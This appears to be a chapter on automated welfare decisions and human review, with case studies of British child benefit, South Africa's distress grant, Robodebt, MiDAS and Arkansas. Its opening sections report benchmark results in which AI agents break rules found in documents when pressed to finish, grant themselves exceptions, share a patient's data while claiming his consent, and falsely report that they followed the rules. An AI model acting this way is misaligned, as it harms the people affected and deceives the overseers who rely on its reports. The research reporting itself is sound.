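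In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's compliance with a rule depends on where it reads the rule. They built simulated workplaces with staff directories, internal documents and software tools, and gave agents 97 kinds of task that nobody could finish without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures while the second signatory was away. In one version, the user stated the rule when assigning the task. In another, it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each task with added pressure to finish, telling the agent to complete the work and sending it back whenever it stopped early.

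| Share of runs in which the agent broke the rule | User stated the rule | Rule in a document | Rule in a document, with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.4% | 59.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17.0% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.2% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.2% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
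| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 1.5% | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The average violation rate was 4.7% when the user stated the rule and 32.2% when the rule was in a document. The agents had seldom overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure to finish, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. The agents often gave themselves an exception. In one run, Gemma 4 12B noted that an emergency payment route was only for resending money that a bank had returned, then used it to release a research grant that lacked a signature.

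A third version of each task tested for excessive caution by including no rule and a circumstance that allowed the action. On average, the 12 models took the action in 88% of these runs. GLM 5.3 took it in 94.3% and almost never broke a rule in the other versions, so at least one recent model could usually tell a permitted action from a forbidden one. But the rules' wording never conflicts with their purpose in these tasks, so the results don't show whether GLM 5.3 would accept a boat as a home.

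*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents working for people who had to get past gatekeepers. In 47 cases based on real ones, the agents had to get care or equipment for a patient by dealing with simulated insurers, clinics and suppliers. The 14 models included Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The agents achieved everything the patient needed in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, in 81.6% of its runs, and in 52.5% of its runs it succeeded without breaking a rule.

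Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent. In one case, a patient let Claude Opus 5 contact his primary care office. The agent also booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had agreed. The study did not compare the models with people, and professional advocates may break some of these rules too.

### Strict with a claimant, lax in its own task

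Models may give most weight to what the person instructing them has asked for, which would explain both sets of results. In the exception tests, the prompt presents the policy as part of the job, and the claimant is a stranger who wants something else, so the model would refuse the claimant. In the agent tests, the job is to pay a bill or order toner, and the rule is one of many things the model reads along the way, so the model would break the rule. The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, because they moved the rule and left the rest of the task unchanged. In a sample of violations under pressure, the agents cited the user's goal as a reason in 83%. Katz and Zamir's finding that models follow either law or justice, whichever the prompt names, also supports this explanation.

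Another difference is that "no" fully answers a yes-or-no question but leaves an agent's task unfinished. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training models both to obey social rules and to help users creates a conflict, and that pressure from a user can change which aim the model follows. They didn't test this by changing a model's training.

Some agents break rules because they can't find a permitted way to finish. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a route they knew was safe, the share of its runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. For Muse Spark 1.2, it rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. A refused claimant is in a similar position if no honest answer lets her complete the form.

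Part of the contrast may come from comparing different models, but Llama 4 Maverick appears on both sides. It was one of the Llama models that, as a group, were stricter than people in 55 of the 60 exception conditions, yet as a purchasing assistant it never complied when an employee mentioned a deadline, the wording was neutral and the fine was small. A more direct test would give one model the same rule both to enforce against a claimant and to obey in its own task, but no study here did this.

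An agent that handles claims from start to finish could make both mistakes on the same claim. Suppose the council tells it to clear the day's heating claims, and an internal manual says that staff must write to applicants for missing details before refusing them. The agent might refuse the boat dweller because her type of home isn't on the menu, and skip the letter because waiting for a reply would leave the claim open. Putting the duty to write in the main instruction would probably help, since a rule's position affected whether models followed it in the simulated workplaces. The council would still have to check the agent's actions against its software logs, because models sometimes falsely report that they followed the rules. In a sample of violations under pressure, Lee and colleagues found such false reports in 12 of 20 runs with Gemma 4 26B and 12 of 19 with Muse Glimmer 30B.

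## Experiments and field studies on human reviewers: do they catch the machine's mistakes?

The usual safeguard for someone like the boat dweller is an officer who checks the software's decision. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for such a check. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Its designers would not have included broken legs, because they are rare and there are countless other facts like them.

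The boat is a broken leg in this sense, because one fact outside the record settles the claim. But people think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have, and Meehl generally favoured formulas. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies had found clinicians' judgement more accurate than statistical prediction.

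Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two of its 20 mistakes are broken-leg cases. A reviewer who overrides only those two raises the number of correct decisions to 82. Another reviewer also overrides both, but overrides 18 more cases effectively at random. About three of the 18 will be mistakes by the model and about 15 will be correct decisions that she reverses, so the total falls to about 71. In a study of overall accuracy she would appear to do harm, although she corrected the model's mistake in every novel case.

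### Call screeners who rejected faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a software fault that researchers could not ethically have created. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were wrong, though usually only slightly. The researchers later worked out the correct scores.

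The screeners often made up for the fault. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Of the families they then visited, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose correct score was higher, and to 15% of the others. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to send a report for investigation if the software rated it highest-risk. They still sent only 66% of the reports with this rating, and 57% of those that received it by mistake.

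The evidence is weaker that screeners catch scores that are too high, the mistake that would worry a wrongly flagged family. Except among the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to drop these cases. The fault also caused ordinary errors, which were easier to catch than novel cases would be because screeners could look up the correct family history in the county's database. They had learned to do this before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who started later would do as well.

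### Managers and judges who overruled good predictions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but 445 managers could hire whomever they preferred. New workers stayed longer after the firms introduced the test, which mattered because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. However, managers who more often passed over better-rated applicants hired people who left sooner. When a manager did this at a rate one standard deviation above average, the people hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time.

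These managers might have had unusually weak green applicants to choose from. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers passed over but hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the estimate for yellows was imprecise. Exceptions also brought no clear gain in output per hour at firms that recorded it. The main weakness is that the data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where better-rated applicants had turned the job down.

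Bail provides a stricter test, because the law in the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* gave judges one aim. They had to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, which the study calls misconduct. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the 62 judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. For each judge $j$, the researchers calculated:

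$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with those it rated safest. If a judge releases 80 defendants and 16 commit misconduct, and 14 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the difference is 2.5 percentage points. Comparing them at the same release rate keeps a judge from looking unskilled just for being lenient.

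The judges jailed some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so the researchers could not observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which allowed the researchers to estimate those outcomes from the decisions of lenient judges. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

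The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from facts the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

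A court can't easily give discretion only to its best judges, because estimates of individual judges' performance are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest instead training all judges to look for the facts that the better ones use.

### Trials in which staff received a score

More recent field experiments are more favourable to human judgement. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial on 4,681 reports to an American child-protection agency. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports with the score as without it.

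The improvement came mostly in complicated reports, including those where staff had said they were uncertain. The teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through family history and left them more attention for other facts, such as a recent change at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone. They relied on statistical modelling for this comparison because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself.

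*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, so they show that a score can help people but provide less evidence about whether people notice when it is wrong.

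In an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Managers may have known things about the cases or the analysts that were not available to the algorithm.

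Differences in procedure may explain why the bail judges did much worse than the child-protection teams. The judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The teams had details of the latest phone call and could question one another. But extra information isn't enough, since the hiring managers could interview applicants and still made poor exceptions.

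### Automation bias and the rules that require a reviewer

Reviewers can also trust software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice without properly considering information that contradicts it. An officer who misses a fraud because the filter didn't flag it makes an error of omission. One who refuses the boat dweller because the filter flagged her, despite a mooring receipt in the file, makes an error of commission.

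*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. It also cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice.

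Following the software may also be safer for the reviewer's career. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. Public pressure doesn't necessarily make judges use the advice better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

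An officer checking heating claims would have similar incentives. Her name is on the file if she pays a claim the filter flagged and it turns out to be fraudulent, but her manager will probably never find out if she confirms a wrongful refusal.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some stress the reviewer's discretion, and some require "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes faulty systems easier to adopt and shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

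Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human review works, and get public approval before using either. This is sensible, and the child-protection trials show that agencies can produce such evidence. Green also says that an agency should change or stop using an algorithm that ignores something essential. But an agency can do this only once somebody has noticed the omission, so novel cases are a good reason to keep a human reviewer even if reviewers do poorly on average.

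### How the question limits the correction

A reviewer's power depends on what the software asks. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe this using an idea from the theory of computation, in which a machine can pause and consult an outside source of answers. Here the outside source is a person. Let $x$ be the recorded claim, $g$ the software's calculation, $h$ the officer's answer and $y$ the decision. Their three arrangements are roughly:

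$$\text{Trivial monitoring:}\quad y = g(x)\ \text{ or no decision}$$

$$\text{Endpoint action:}\quad y = h(g(x))$$

$$\text{Involved interaction:}\quad a_1 = h(q_1(x)),\quad a_2 = h(q_2(x, a_1)),\ \dots,\quad y = g(x, a_1, a_2, \dots)$$

In trivial monitoring, the officer sees "refuse" and can only let the decision proceed or stop it. If she stops it, the boat dweller avoids a refusal but doesn't get her grant, because the officer cannot enter a different answer.

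With endpoint action, the software finishes its work and the officer then chooses the result, such as paying, refusing or asking for documents. But she sees only $g(x)$, which might be a score of 0.7 and an address shared with 39 other claims. A fraudster using a false address could produce the same screen, and if the officer has no other information, she must treat both claimants alike.

In involved interaction, the officer answers questions from the software during the calculation ($q_1$, $q_2$ and so on), and each answer ($a_1$, $a_2$) can change the next step. The first question might be whether the shared address is a single building. The officer phones the applicant and answers that it is a marina, so the software repeats the address check with each mooring as a separate home. The next question is how the boat is heated, and the software then recalculates the payment. The officer has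 reopened the case, whereas before she could only approve or replace the software's result.

Asking questions in stages also makes some choices manageable. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions but can't choose from a list of all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible combinations of answers. But longer exchanges tire reviewers and make it harder to establish whose decision caused a mistake. Reviewers might also answer many questions that have no effect on the software's result. The theory describes what a reviewer could change under each arrangement, but doesn't measure how often real reviewers would do so.

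A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how little human monitoring can achieve when the software was not built for the case. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its programmers had given it no way to classify a pedestrian crossing there, so for 4.1 seconds it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a person's reaction time. The operator had been looking down, but the car had also driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring her to act. Chiodo and colleagues note that legal liability fell on her, not the company.

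### Repair work and exceptions made in advance

Counting how often staff override a score misses the work they do before it appears. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of observation at a child-welfare agency, where caseworkers gathered information about families and entered it into algorithms. When the systems worked badly, caseworkers had to do "repair work" to fix the disruption to decisions and office procedures, with little time and under pressure from the organisation. An agency that recorded only how often staff accepted a score could mistake this effort for evidence that the software was working well. The study also describes a simple tool that led to better results for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions needed to use it properly.

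Some institutions apply human judgement when they set up the software rather than when they review individual cases. Kiviat, Greene and Yoon (2026) interviewed landlords and executives of tenant-screening companies, which check applicants' credit, criminal and eviction records. According to Ari Waldman's Jotwell review of their article, smaller landlords often phoned an applicant to ask about a problem in the record, and some forgave even serious criminal histories if the explanation persuaded them. Larger landlords worked with screening companies to decide in advance which problems the software should ignore.

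The built-in exceptions favoured people whose difficulties the executives could easily imagine. Many landlords overlooked medical debt because they knew illness could ruin a careful family, and student debt because they thought well of people who had paid for an education. An exception also required data that separated the excusable cases from the rest. The larger landlords had to ignore all past evictions or none, so they made no exception for blameless tenants, which would also have covered the worst ones.

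Like a simpler rule, an exception built into the software helps people who would never ask for an exception. But someone has to think of it in advance, so a council that added one for people living on boats would still need a reviewer for other kinds of home it had overlooked.

### When a review is likely to help

The reviewer most needs information that the model lacks. For the heating grant, the officer should see what the applicant wrote in her own words and preferably be able to phone her. To discourage overrides based on imagined exceptions, the agency could require the officer to name the fact outside the record that justifies each override. Colleagues could then check whether such facts separate honest claims from fraudulent ones.

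The reviewer also needs time. At twenty minutes each, the 24,400 flagged claims in the national scheme would occupy about five officers. At two minutes each, they would take half of one officer's time, but she could do little more than read the score and agree with it. She also needs the authority to pay a claim that fits no category or send it back for recalculation. She may be reluctant to use that authority if her manager judges her by how quickly she clears the queue or how often she agrees with the filter.

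Feedback is the hardest condition to meet because, with selective labels, the officer will seldom learn that a claim she refused was honest. The agency could fully investigate a random sample of the refusals she confirmed and tell her the results. It could also add test claims to her queue, including some from eligible people on boats, and count how many she pays.

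## Audits, inquiries and court cases on welfare systems

If an agency never samples its own refusals, an auditor or a judge may eventually examine them. They can read internal papers and question officials, so they can often establish where a claim went wrong. They can also distinguish causes that look the same to the person refused. The software may have had no category for her circumstances, or it may have had the right category but the wrong data. The policy may have been unlawful even if the data were accurate, or the agency may have wanted to refuse people to save money.

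### Travel records and British child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may accept a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child is 16, so a family that moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving the benefit for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending auditor, describes HMRC's attempt to find such families.

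Airlines send the Home Office passenger details before each flight. HMRC asked the Home Office to use these records to identify claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned that the records could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. In a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and dropped cases where the claimant still worked in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. Those who did not reply lost the benefit.

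The pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the travel data matched 4,262 of them. Staff removed 527 because of the payroll check and 79 for other reasons, such as the claimant having died. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 families and found 61% of them ineligible. This looked like a good result, because its other child benefit checks found fraud or error in 50% of cases. HMRC estimated that the scheme would save £14 for every £1 it cost, while the government usually expects at least £3. A cross-government board recommended using the data more widely.

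Press reports later put the share of wrongly flagged cases in the pilot at 46%. That figure includes the 527 people whom staff removed before suspending any payments, so it measures how often a family flagged by the travel data was eligible. Of the families whose payments were suspended, 1,411 (39%) turned out to be eligible.

HMRC changed the process before the full rollout in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were delayed, so it brought in temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, so HMRC moved that check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Staff agreed this at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area now received an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered the previous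 five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

By late October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. It realised around mid-October, as calls increased, that it needed to act, but it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. Its performance measures covered ineligible claims and money saved, but did not directly cover what happened to eligible families. At the end of October it stopped opening enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

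### Journeys that the records could not describe

A passenger record shows that somebody intended to fly, so a mother who cancelled a trip at the last minute because her child was ill could be recorded as leaving the UK. The first rollout used only flight records, so a family that flew to France and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned. The same might happen to a family from Northern Ireland that flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the land border. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland. In other cases the supposed absence had ended before the child was born, a mistake that the longer five-year period made more likely.

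Some records were wrong because they attached a journey to the wrong person. In the cases of the cancelled trip and the return through Dublin, every item in the record could have been correct. The matching software could not represent a person who came home without a recorded flight, and it treated the missing flight as a sign that she lived abroad.

These people's cases were new to the software, but HMRC knew about the limits of the data and had designed the payroll check partly because of them. However, that check could not clear parents who were self-employed, or who looked after their children full-time and had no payslips. The department wanted to save money, but the audit report does not suggest that HMRC meant to stop paying eligible families or that the suspensions were unlawful.

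HMRC told the auditors that it had made no automated decisions, because staff suspended every payment by hand. But HMRC had removed from the process the one record that would have given staff a reason to disagree with the match, so this was the weak form of review described in the previous section.

The share of suspended families known to be eligible rose as HMRC worked through the files. The National Audit Office gives these results as of April 2026:

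| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 59% of the suspended families were eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot. Running the payroll check first would have spared up to 5,327 families from suspension. But about 48% of the other 18,467 were also eligible, so the missing check explains only part of the difference. HMRC attributes the increase to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some families living abroad may have regained the benefit this way despite being ineligible.

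HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letters, so the people it counted as ineligible may include eligible families who never saw the letter or could not collect the documents. The pilot required a lot of paperwork, which may have raised its 61% success rate, because when eligibility is harder to prove, more people are found ineligible and the targeting looks more accurate.

HMRC put the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It saved about £6,300 per ineligible claim, almost the same as planned, so the shortfall came from finding about 9,500 such claims instead of 20,475. HMRC has not yet calculated the cost of repairing the scheme, including handling more than 22,500 calls. It has paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

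The scheme restarted in March 2026. HMRC now checks payroll records first and gives families at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. It made these changes within about five months, once enough people had complained.

It is uncertain whether the more careful version can deliver the planned savings. HMRC forecasts savings of £366 million over five years, assuming about 75,000 ineligible claims, or 15,000 a year. In late April it was opening 100 enquiries a week, equivalent to 5,200 a year, and it intends to expand.

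The National Audit Office does not want HMRC to give up on such methods, and there is a fair case for them. HMRC compared the scheme with asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, which would have bothered millions of families to find a few thousand ineligible ones. The first rollout reached about 0.3% of claimants. But HMRC considered only the paperwork in this comparison. It had described the effect on eligible families as a small administrative burden, when in fact they lost their money before filling in the form.

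### South Africa's distress grant

The dispute in South Africa involves a much poorer group and many more refusals. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the pandemic, and pays R370 a month to about 8 million working-age adults. Applicants must have less than R624 a month. The government set that limit at roughly the food poverty line, but the line had risen to R855 by August 2026, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026).

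Private companies built the first application platforms. Daily Maverick (2026) lists a website, a WhatsApp service and a free menu service for mobile phones. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) assessed the applications itself. From April 2022, people could apply only electronically. SASSA compared each application with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil registration. It also asked banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month, and refused anyone who had received more than R624. If the databases conflicted with the bank's information, SASSA relied on the bank's information.

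The regulations excluded people with "income" or "financial support" above the limit but defined neither term. In practice, the bank check counted every deposit and could not take account of whose money it was or why it had arrived.

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. People who had failed the check on their bank accounts described 230 transfers. Of these, 109 were occasional donations, many of them possibly from someone in the same household, and 51 were sums the person was holding for somebody else. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and sometimes received the payments in the respondent's account. Another respondent's sister had sent money for travel to a job interview.

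The check can also count the same money twice. If a man earns R1,000 and sends R700 of it to his sister, SASSA counts R1,700 of income for two people who have R1,000 between them, and refuses both.

In the survey, 71% of rejections cited another source of income, but the researchers judged that only 24% of respondents had too much income to qualify. These figures need some caution because the researchers relied on self-reported income, and their sample was younger and better educated than actual applicants. They also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case against the grant's rules. The survey is more useful for explaining how refusals happened than for estimating how many there were.

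Refused applicants could appeal, but the rules prohibited new evidence, and the appeal ran the same checks again. The woman whose mother used her account therefore had no way to explain this in an appeal. The official in charge of appeals told The Citizen that most people who appealed now realised that appealing might not help them.

### The High Court's ruling and the cost of changing the rules

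Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled against the government on almost every point in the High Court in Pretoria on 23 January 2025. The court declared the online-only rule, the database checks, the bank check and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. It defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular support that the person has a legal right to.

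The government argued that applying online was simple, and that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a relative or their chief. Judge Twala replied that many poor people in rural areas had no phone, no signal or no experience with computers, and that applicants for other grants could get help at an office. By the time of the hearing, the government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

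Both sides also accepted that the databases were out of date. People were still listed as students or insured workers after they had stopped being either. The applicants cited a 2021 report that estimated SASSA had wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million people. The report projected this figure from the age of the unemployment data rather than by counting files.

The National Treasury defended the checks as a safeguard against fraud. South Africa spends about R250 billion a year on social grants, and this grant is a tempting target. The Treasury considered bank records the most reliable evidence of what someone has to live on, and objected that ignoring gifts and loans, however large, would lead to absurd results. This objection is reasonable. Under the court's definition, a man whose rich brother voluntarily sends him R5,000 every month would have insufficient means,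 because he has no legal right to the money. Judge Twala agreed that the state needed safeguards and allowed it to keep asking applicants about gifts.

Judge Twala's most serious finding was that the government used the online-only rule and both checks to keep the number of recipients down. The judge concluded this because the government accepted that about 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million, and because it had argued that a narrower definition of income would be too expensive. The Treasury denied the finding and said the online process existed to prevent fraud and remove people who did not qualify.

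The evidence shows that the government knew the checks excluded eligible people and kept them. SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. It is harder to prove that anyone chose the checks because they excluded people. Judge Twala inferred this from the budget and the government's arguments, and an appeal court could agree that the checks were unreasonable without accepting the inference.

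The judgment is also inconsistent about the Treasury's cost estimate for a narrower definition of income. One passage describes an increase *by* up to R60 billion a year, and another an increase *to* R60 billion. The second is more plausible, because an extra R60 billion would pay R370 a month to 13.5 million more people, and only about 10 million eligible people were going without the grant.

At the appeal on 25 August 2026, the Treasury gave much higher cost figures. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports a range of R93 billion to R139 billion a year, while Roberts gives R109 billion as the upper end. Paying R370 a month to 8.5 million people costs about R38 billion a year. But the Treasury's figures include larger grants and a higher income limit, which the High Court had also ordered, so they don't show what it would cost to assess people correctly under the existing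 limit.

Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, argued that a government short of money should openly change who qualifies. Besides being honest, lowering the limit to R400 would exclude the least poor of those who now qualify, and they could see why. A faulty bank check may save the same amount by excluding a woman who has nothing but whose mother borrowed her account.

Herman van Eeden, representing the social development department and SASSA, told the court that about 15 million people were in the system and that replacing automated checks with officials would bring "administrative paralysis". Brickhill answered that the order on applications only gave new applicants the option of going to an office. The government said it had installed self-help kiosks, but Brickhill said these were a pilot in some offices. Van Eeden accepted that outdated databases wrongly excluded some people, and said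 they could appeal and have the information corrected.

That remedy works for a man whom the database still lists as a student, because somebody can correct his record, but not for the church members' payments, which the bank recorded accurately. For those, SASSA would have to add a category for money that belongs to somebody else, or let an official accept an explanation.

The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it finalises a permanent replacement. The Institute for Economic Justice, in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), accuses the Treasury of pressing SASSA to apply similar checks to other grants. If the government wins, pensioners and parents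 could have their deposits treated the same way.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas care algorithm

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the claimant could not produce old payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year. For example, if a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job and then claimed benefits for six months, the software would assign her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. It would then count A$1,000 as undeclared in every fortnight of her claim, although she had earned nothing in that time.

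Irregular work is common among people who claim benefits, so it was foreseeable. The tax data were also usually accurate. The main fault of Australia's Robodebt scheme was its policy, because the law required the government to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. The government openly aimed to save money and had announced the scheme as a budget measure. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that officials had continued despite the legal doubts. In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

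Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS software in October 2013. When an employer's records differed from a worker's, the software could send the worker a questionnaire and record fraud if no answer came within ten days. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment. In effect, the software treated an unexplained difference as fraud, although a worker and an employer can easily disagree about a week's pay without either lying.

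The agency later reviewed its decisions up to August 2015. It found mistakes in 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and in 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but they clearly let many mistakes through. The system had no category for honest disagreement, and its procedure denied people a fair hearing. The fines also brought in money, but that alone doesn't prove that the state wanted false findings. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the claimants to seek damages.

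In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm that sorted people into groups using answers to a long assessment. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Under the same system, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

The amputee is a true novel case, because the question did not fit even though it was answered correctly. Other people in Arkansas lost hours of care to an ordinary programming error. The algorithm was supposed to account for cerebral palsy, but the company that wrote the software had coded this wrongly. The error came out only because people sued and their lawyer could question the algorithm's designer. A state court struck down the new rule in 2018, but it did so because Arkansas had adopted the rule without proper public notice.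 The state said it wanted assessments to be more consistent than the nurses' had been, which was a legitimate aim. The litigation did not establish that the state had chosen the algorithm to cut care.

### What investigators are unlikely to see

Auditors and judges mostly look at systems that have already gone badly wrong, because nobody has a reason to open an inquiry into a check that stops improper payments and rarely causes problems for anyone else. We therefore can't use these five cases to work out how often automated welfare checks fail, or whether they do worse than officials would.

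A system can fail without drawing complaints. HMRC and the board that approved the British pilot considered it a success, although nearly two in five of the families whose benefits were suspended were eligible. If the rollout had kept the same error rate but grown more slowly, the audit office might never have investigated.

Investigations are also more likely when a fault affects many people, which may be why most of the circumstances in these files are not very unusual. Thousands of people come home by ferry, hold money for a relative or work for half the year, and the agencies generally knew about them. In these files, institutions more often went ahead despite a known gap than failed to foresee a case. A refusal that affects forty boats at one marina would probably not reach a national auditor, so such refusals may be more common than official reports suggest.

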